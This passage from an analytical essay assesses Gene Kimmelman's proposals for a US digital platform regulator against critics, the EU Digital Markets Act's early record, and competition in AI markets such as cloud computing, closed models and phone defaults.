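The standard would also block many harmless deals. Kimmelman writes that the regulator would block mergers with "no clear competitive benefit", but a platform's purchase of a company that makes scheduling software for its warehouses may not affect competition at all. Start-ups would lose some of their most likely buyers. Kimmelman himself says that investors favour young companies that hope to sell to a platform, so some of that money might disappear instead of moving to companies that intend to compete. A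 presumption against platform acquisitions, which the platform could rebut by showing that a deal would do no harm, would address purchases like Instagram with fewer of these drawbacks.

### Duties and codes

The Digital Platform Agency paper keeps interoperability and non-discrimination but derives them from two old principles of English and American common law. A duty of care requires a business to anticipate and reduce the harm its activities may cause. Courts applied it to railways whose locomotives threw out cinders that could set barns on fire. A duty to deal requires the provider of an essential service to offer it to everyone on fair terms, as a ferryman had to carry anyone who wanted to cross. Congress would write both duties into law, and the agency would work out what they require of a search engine or a social network. The duty to deal would bind only "systemically important"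 platforms, a category that includes those with bottleneck power.

A Code Council, half from industry and half representing the public, would draft most of the detailed rules. It would have up to six months to propose a code, and the public would have up to three months to comment. The agency's three commissioners would then review the code and adopt, amend or reject it. Wheeler and colleagues set no deadline for that review. The agency could also write rules without the council and fine companies that broke them. It would only advise the antitrust agencies on mergers, whereas in February Kimmelman had wanted a regulator with the power to block them.

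The authors borrowed the idea of codes from industries such as electricity, where companies followed voluntary reliability policies until the 2003 blackout in the American Northeast. Congress then made reliability standards mandatory. Wheeler had learned a similar lesson when he helped write a consumer code for mobile phone companies. Each company had a veto because the code required consensus, and when the companies later amended it, some did not follow the change.

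The council fits badly with Kimmelman's earlier worry about capture, in which an agency comes to serve the firms it oversees. In February he wanted Congress to prevent this by defining the agency's powers precisely. Six months later he and his co-authors proposed giving industry half the seats on the council, which would draft the rules. The commissioners could overrule the council, but they would depend on it for technical knowledge, and the biggest platforms could send the best-prepared people. The arrangement offers speed and expertise, but these may not justify the risk of capture.

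### Is antitrust the cheaper mistake?

In *Tech Platforms and Market Power*, Lambert (2021) insists on comparing real institutions, with all their faults, and on counting what a government gives up when it picks one policy over another. In his example, Policy A brings benefits of $70 million but costs $40 million in compliance and prevents useful transactions worth $20 million, a net gain of $10 million. Policy B brings benefits of only $50 million, but it costs $20 million in compliance and prevents useful transactions worth $5 million, a net gain of $25 million. Although Policy A's benefits exceed its costs, choosing it over B would leave society $15 million worse off.

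Lambert applies this method to antitrust, fixed rules of conduct and continuing supervision by an agency. Antitrust is slow and its outcomes are hard to predict. Fixed rules need more information than the people writing them are likely to have, so they forbid useful conduct by mistake. A supervising agency has a broad remit, is open to political pressure and never finishes its work, which makes it a constant target for companies seeking favours. He concludes that antitrust's faults probably do the least harm.

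His method is sound, but the slowness of antitrust litigation now looks more harmful than it did when he wrote. The Google search case was a year old then, and it took five years to reach a judgment that left Google's payments in place. Kimmelman also wants an agency in addition to antitrust, so the relevant comparison for him is between antitrust alone and antitrust with a regulator.

That comparison favours Kimmelman less clearly because regulation can weaken antitrust. In *Trinko* the Supreme Court treated the existence of telephone regulation as a reason for antitrust courts to hold back. Kimmelman asked Congress to prevent this by stating plainly that a platform law would not displace antitrust. The 1996 Telecommunications Act had a clause meant to preserve antitrust, but he acknowledges that it proved insufficient.

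At the Brookings Institution panel, Leslie Overton, a former Antitrust Division official whose law firm's clients include Google, questioned why regulation would be faster than antitrust enforcement, since companies would sue over an agency's rules too. Kimmelman agreed that they would sue, but said everyone in the market would know what to expect from a proposed rule even while the lawsuits continued. This is an advantage if the rule is likely to survive, but courts and new chairmen kept overturning the FCC's broadband rules, so nobody could rely on them much. Asked about political meddling, Kimmelman said only that every agency faces it and that his proposed agency would not regulate speech.

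ITIF disputes the need for a regulator at all. In its guide, it points out that advertisers divide their budgets among Google, Meta and TikTok, and that Google and Meta overtook earlier leaders. It asks for evidence of sustained harm, such as high prices or less innovation, before governments regulate, and recommends that they first enforce or amend existing competition law. Kimmelman and Ariel Ezrachi, a competition scholar at Oxford, had already answered the general point in *The Challenges to (Re)forming a Platform Economy for the People* (2020). They accept that many markets correct themselves but think that platforms have gained enough power to distort competition. They call for "measured" antitrust intervention together with fuller regulation, and want companies to keep investing in innovation. TikTok's rise makes them look overconfident about social networks, but it supports ITIF's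 case less on search, where Judge Mehta found no rival taking share from Google.

William Rogerson and Howard Shelanski, two scholars of antitrust and regulation, come closest to a workable compromise. In a 2020 article that Wheeler and colleagues quote at length, they defend limited rules on access and interconnection but reject the heavier controls that governments place on public utilities. Their best example is the FCC's 2003 rule letting mobile customers keep their numbers when they changed company. The rule made switching much easier and is widely thought to have increased competition. It required no judgment about prices or motives, and anyone could tell whether a number had moved. A ban on unreasonable discrimination would require such judgments, and compliance would be harder to check. On this reasoning, Congress should begin with data portability and basic interoperability and be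 slower to adopt the rest of Kimmelman's list.

### Congress and the European test

In June 2021 the House Judiciary Committee approved a group of bills that came fairly close to his list and that Lambert describes as likely to restructure the digital landscape. They included the ACCESS Act on interoperability, an earlier version of which Kimmelman had endorsed in the Senate, and bills on self-preferencing and acquisitions. These bills relied on the existing antitrust agencies, but in 2022 Senator Michael Bennet proposed a new commission with a code council much like the one in the August paper. None of the bills passed, and in 2025 ITIF still listed the United States among the countries that rely on existing competition law. Others at Public Knowledge also supported a digital regulator. Harold Feld made a broader case in *The Case for the Digital Platform Act*, which Kimmelman recommended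 to senators, and Charlotte Slaiman urged Congress to learn from similar British plans.

The nearest real test is therefore the DMA, whose obligations took effect in March 2024. It covers companies with annual EU sales above €7.5 billion or a market value above €75 billion, if one of their services has more than 45 million monthly users and 10,000 business users in the EU. These thresholds are much easier to check than bottleneck power, but they measure size, so a large platform can meet them even if its customers also use its competitors.

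Kimmelman welcomed the law at a Harvard event in October 2022. Goldston and Lourenco report in *Former DOJ Official Gene Kimmelman Talks Digital Market Regulation* that he predicted the companies would have to comply outside Europe too, because "they can't run two fundamentally different businesses." But when Apple opened the iPhone to rival app stores in 2024, it did so only in the European Union.

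The early record favours him on speed. The European Commission opened its first investigations in March 2024 and in April 2025 fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million. That took thirteen months, whereas the American government took nearly four years to establish that Google had broken the law in search. Both companies challenged the fines in court, so the final outcome will take longer, and a fine does not by itself make a company comply.

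The law also put a version of the Snapchat example into practice. It requires dominant messaging services, but not social networks, to connect with competitors that ask, starting with messages between two people and adding groups and calls later. Meta announced WhatsApp's first connections in November 2025, twenty months after the duty began, with two little-known apps, BirdyChat and Haiket. Signal, a much better-known rival, had said it would not connect because its users would lose privacy. Kimmelman had expected the dominant firm to resist interoperability but had not considered that an established competitor might refuse it.

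There is much less evidence on whether Europeans now have better or cheaper services, which matters most. ITIF opposes the law but notes that some smaller European firms say it has improved their position against American rivals. Those firms have an interest in saying so, and their customers may not have benefited. A proper test would compare prices, switching and the survival of new companies in Europe with those in countries that have no such law, but little research of that kind existed by the end of 2025. Experience with the DMA also does not show how Kimmelman's merger standard would work. The law requires the largest platforms to report their acquisitions, but it lets the Commission ban acquisitions only for a limited period, and only after a platform has systematically broken the rules.

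## How far the argument carries over to AI

Kimmelman has said very little about AI markets. His clearest statement came on 8 October 2025, at a Senate Commerce Committee hearing about government pressure on technology companies, and only two sentences of his written testimony dealt with competition in AI. In one, he asked Congress for antitrust tools that could "pry open" both the technology platforms and the emerging AI market. In the other, he complained that the Google search ruling let Google pay Apple, Samsung, Motorola and the mobile carriers unlimited sums to promote its search and AI services. He wanted Congress to set "guardrails" so that neither Google nor anyone else could dominate AI.

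In written answers in the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *Shut Your App* (2026), Kimmelman told Senator Amy Klobuchar that companies that build AI models from other people's work should pay licence fees or royalties, as already happens in music and broadcasting. He told Senator Maria Cantwell that antitrust was essential but not sufficient, and that Congress should make cases against dominant platforms easier to bring and add rules against discrimination. Harvard Kennedy School (2026) also listed him, alongside Wheeler, on a February panel about what competition needs in a world of generative AI. None of the Senate evidence applies his theory of tipping to AI, but his allies have done some of that work.

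### Government pressure and the regulator

Most of the testimony was about the media. Kimmelman objected to the broadcaster Nexstar's plan to buy its rival TEGNA, which would give Nexstar more than 250 stations reaching almost 80 percent of households, about twice the limit Congress had set. He was just as worried about the FCC, whose chairman, Brendan Carr, had threatened ABC and the stations that carry it over remarks by the comedian Jimmy Kimmel. Nexstar, whose merger needed the FCC's approval, and the other largest station groups dropped Kimmel's show within hours. Kimmelman said he had seen nothing like it in more than 45 years.

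He thinks the two problems are connected. He told Cantwell that politicians can always pressure the media, but "the fewer the owners the easier it is to make that pressure succeed." On this view, competition protects speech as well as keeping prices down.

The episode raises a problem for Kimmelman's own proposal, though. He modeled his platform regulator on the FCC, and his February 2020 design included the power to review mergers, which gave Carr his leverage over Nexstar. Kimmelman's assurance that the agency would not regulate speech is not very reassuring, because the Communications Act already forbids the FCC to censor broadcasters and Carr made his threat anyway. An official who must approve every acquisition Google makes could complain to the company about its chatbot's answers without issuing an order about speech.

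This seems a good reason to prefer the August 2020 version, in which the agency would only advise on mergers, and to prefer rules that leave officials little discretion. Lina Khan, who chaired the FTC under President Biden, described a related danger in an interview with Krugman (2026), *Lina Khan on AI and More*. She said that the heads of the big technology companies had made it a priority to win favour with the White House and might obtain rules that help them against start-ups.

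### Computing power

Training and running a large AI model takes enormous numbers of specialised chips, which many developers rent from cloud companies. Wheeler told a meeting at the European Parliament in January 2026 that computing power is one of three places where a few firms could control AI, along with data and the models themselves. According to the published text, Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026), Amazon, Microsoft and Google have roughly two-thirds of the world's cloud computing. All three also compete in AI, so they sell an essential input to their own rivals.

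Cloud computing meets two of Kimmelman's conditions for tipping. The first is scale. Wheeler cites a McKinsey estimate that companies could spend more than $5 trillion on AI data centres by 2030. The second is reliance on one provider, because a cloud company can tie customers in with long contracts, bundled services and prices that are hard to compare. Network effects are mostly missing, since a developer gains nothing directly when another developer rents from the same cloud. Cloud computing therefore looks more like cable than like Facebook. An important difference from cable is that a new data centre can serve customers a thousand miles away, while a second cable company has to dig up the same street as the first.

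The two-thirds figure also doesn't by itself show that the market is highly concentrated. If three equal firms share two-thirds of a market, each has about 22.2 percent, and together they add 3 × 22.2² ≈ 1,480 points to the HHI. If many small firms share the rest, the total stays below the current 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market, and far below anything Kimmelman and Cooper found for communications services. Unequal shares would raise the HHI, and a narrower market definition might too, because cloud figures include ordinary office computing, and fewer companies can supply the chips for a leading AI model. Khan recalls that the FTC was hearing complaints about the chip designer Nvidia as well as the cloud companies.

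Khan also argues that companies renting out computing power have a conflict of interest, because they earn more when AI models use a lot of it and so have less reason to want efficient models. She wrote this after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, released a model that rivalled American ones and used computing power much more efficiently. The conflict is real, but DeepSeek's success also counts against the idea that only the owners of the largest data centres can compete.

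### Models

Most leading models are closed, so customers can use them only through services the developer controls. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own or rented machines. Wheeler cites researchers at MIT and Georgia Tech who found that closed models account for about 80 percent of use and 96 percent of revenue. At those shares, closed models earn about six times as much as open ones for the same amount of use.

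Wheeler attributes this to lock-in. A company that builds an application on a closed model connects to it through an application programming interface (API), the set of commands one program uses to call on another. The model's owner controls the API and can change it. When OpenAI changed access to its GPT-3.5 models, developers of hundreds of applications faced costly migrations. But customers may also pay more because closed models do difficult work better. Wheeler describes open models as "increasingly comparable", which makes a sixfold gap hard to explain by quality alone. Still, by late 2026 the best open-weight models, most of them Chinese, were some months behind the leaders.

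More importantly, these figures do not measure concentration. "Closed" describes a way of selling a model, and the companies that sell models this way compete with each other. In late 2026 the lead in model quality kept passing between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, whereas nobody displaced Google from first place in search throughout the period covered by the government's case. The company with the best model does not necessarily have the most customers, and a market can stay tipped after a better product arrives, but a market in which three companies keep overtaking each other in quality does not appear to have tipped.

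Network effects are weak here too, because a person's chatbot does not become much more useful when their friends use the same one. The data advantage is more plausible. An article in ProMarket argues that Google's search monopoly supplied the cash, computing power and data behind its position in AI, and that its range of applications makes long-term competition with it extremely hard. Eight Google employees described the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots, in 2017. Yet Google was slow to use the idea, and people who left the company helped to develop it elsewhere. Google's advantage has made it one of the leaders in AI but has not so far kept competitors out.

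### Access to users

Kimmelman's two sentences about AI were partly about phones, and his reasoning carries over best there. A person can easily use several chatbots but usually carries one phone. Khan notes that most people reach AI models through technology owned by Microsoft, Apple or Google, and says that Google has already gained share by promoting its own AI services in Chrome and search.

The final judgment in the Google search case came two months after Kimmelman's testimony and addressed part of his complaint, because its limits on default contracts also cover Gemini. But the judgment does not cap what Google can pay, so a start-up may still have to outbid Google every year for a place on phones.

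ChatGPT is evidence on the other side, because it won its audience without OpenAI owning a phone, a browser or a search engine. Defaults matter less when people look for a product by name. They may matter more as assistants begin to act for their users, because an assistant that books a trip needs to read messages, check a calendar and open other apps. The company that controls the phone's operating system can reserve those functions for its own assistant. That control is bottleneck power in Kimmelman's sense, since it could prevent a rival with a better model from doing the job.

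Publishers depend on the same companies for readers. Khan says Google used to send readers to other websites, but its AI summaries now keep many of them on Google's own pages, and publishers report steep falls in traffic. The royalties Kimmelman proposes would pay publishers for the use of their work but would not give them another way to reach readers.

### What his allies would do

Khan worries most that a company dominating one layer of the industry will use that position to take over the next. *Antitrust & AI supply chains* examines the same risk across the supply chain for large AI models, along with factors that might lessen or prevent it. Wheeler sums up his regulatory policy as "Prevent bottlenecks and promote diffusion." He wants developers to have non-discriminatory access to data and computing power, and democratic countries to adopt compatible, though not identical, rules.

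He and Bill Baer had made a more specific argument a week after the search remedy, in Brookings' *Google decision demonstrates need to overhaul competition policy for AI era* (2025). Judge Mehta had relied on generative AI to bring competition to search, they wrote, but had done very little to keep generative AI itself competitive. Google was one of the three largest cloud companies and had a great deal of data. They argued that if it came to dominate AI as well, the competition Mehta was counting on would disappear. They also questioned how well judges can make such forecasts, citing a 2012 study in which antitrust cases made up less than half of one percent of civil filings in each of the previous five years.

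This is a fair criticism of what Mehta's order leaves out, although he did extend it to Gemini to prevent this outcome. Baer and Wheeler doubted that AI had already made search competitive because Google had almost 90 percent of traditional search worldwide in August 2025, and a study from that June found that generative AI accounted for less than 1 percent of website traffic. Those figures are too old to establish whether AI has made search competitive by the end of 2026.

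The kind of rule Wheeler wants is sometimes called AI neutrality, after the net neutrality rules that stop broadband companies from favouring some internet traffic. Suppose a cloud company charges its own AI division $2 an hour for a chip and charges a start-up $3, and serves its own division first when chips are scarce. On a project that needs ten million chip-hours, the start-up pays $10 million more and may also finish later. A neutrality rule would forbid both the higher price and the priority for the company's own division. It could still allow a discount for large orders, as long as any customer could get it.

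The rule would be hard to enforce because the $2 is only an entry in the cloud company's accounts, and the company could raise it to $3 without raising the group's overall costs. A regulator would probably need to make the company run the two businesses separately, which Kimmelman proposed for platforms only when faster remedies had failed. The same rule would be easier to check on a phone, where anyone can test whether a rival assistant has access to the calendar.

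### The case for waiting

Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, thinks this kind of planning is premature. The title of Barnett (2026), *A “Minority Report” on Antitrust Policy*, alludes to a story in which police arrest people for crimes they have not yet committed. He objects that American, European and British regulators have opened investigations and considered pre-emptive action in a young market before anyone could identify significant harm to competition.

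Barnett also defends the partnerships that worry Khan, such as Microsoft's with OpenAI, as an efficient division of labour. The developer has the researchers and the model, while the platform has the data centres, the money and the customers. A developer that had to build everything itself might never get started. He adds that such partnerships are often not exclusive. Anthropic, for example, has taken investment from both Amazon and Google.

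But outsiders find exclusivity hard to judge. Khan says that when she was at the FTC, the terms of the partnerships were murky, and the agency was trying to find out whether they gave the big platforms control over their partners' decisions. Private plaintiffs have started to test the question in court. *Can American Antitrust Law Keep Up With Artificial Intelligence? (2026)* cites a class action that users of AI products filed against Microsoft in October 2025, alleging that its partnership with OpenAI restrained competition. Requiring companies to show the contracts to a regulator would answer many of these questions. It would be far less burdensome than a ban on partnerships, and nobody would have to predict which company will win.

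The International Center for Law and Economics (ICLE), a research group generally sceptical of intervention, sides with Barnett. In *Don't Freeze the AI Race at the Starting Line*, ICLE complains that advocates of early action have gone beyond policing misconduct and are trying to prevent a future they fear. In a separate paper on AI assistants and agents, it warns against a "mechanical replication" of regulators' approach to Big Tech.

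These warnings are persuasive about AI models, where the lead keeps changing and a rule written for this year's leaders might bind the wrong firms, but much less so about phones and search. A court has already found that Google unlawfully maintained a monopoly in search, and regulators do not have to guess how it might use default contracts to promote an AI assistant. Kimmelman argues for acting early because it is hard to restore competition once a market has tipped toward one company, so his case is strongest where a company brings its control of an existing bottleneck into the new market.

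The European Union has so far taken roughly this approach. The DMA applies only to the kinds of service on its list, which includes search engines, operating systems, browsers, virtual assistants and cloud computing. The European Commission has not added generative AI as a category, so a chatbot is not covered merely because it uses generative AI, but the law can cover an AI feature that a gatekeeper builds into its search engine or phone software. This approach leaves a gap if an independent chatbot becomes the main way people reach other businesses. For the law's first review, ICLE argued that the DMA's whole structure needed rethinking because of AI, but also warned that rules made before the market settles could discourage innovation.

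### Khan and existing law

Khan argued in the autumn of 2026 that existing law already covers AI, but her argument was largely about harmful products, so it offers limited support for relying on antitrust enforcement alone. Her newspaper article was titled "There Are Plenty of Laws on the Books to Check the A.I. Giants", according to Aslam, Jarenwattananon and Summers (2026) in *Former federal regulator says existing laws already apply to AI*. Common Dreams' *AI Firms Can and Must Face Liability for 'Dangerous, Unvetted Products'* (2026) reports her call to hold companies like OpenAI and Anthropic accountable under existing law.

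Khan does not think enforcement is enough. IANS's *AI self-policing proven failure* (2026) reports that she wanted new legislation alongside investigations and enforcement, and ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026) says she called on Congress to help regulate AI. Her view on competition is close to Kimmelman's. She told Krugman that antitrust law applies to AI, but that a monopoly in one layer of the industry can spread unless there are additional rules, such as a duty to give everyone access on equal terms.

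Herbert Hovenkamp preferred antitrust to regulation for the platforms, but in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity* (2026) he wants standards set in advance for dangerous AI products. He takes Khan to mean that courts and the FTC can deal with such products after the fact. He replies that if this worked well, it would be hard to explain why so many organisations set standards in advance for buildings, electrical goods and medical devices. He doubts that legislators can act quickly enough and would give the job to private standard-setting bodies, perhaps with government members.

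In one of his own examples, makers of steel electrical conduit got their allies to vote against plastic conduit, whatever its merits, at the association that writes American fire and electrical codes. The association reversed itself under the threat of antitrust action, and builders now use plastic conduit widely. The Code Council that Wheeler, Verveer and Kimmelman proposed would give industry half the seats, so an AI code written the same way would need antitrust enforcement to stop the largest developers from using it to exclude their rivals.
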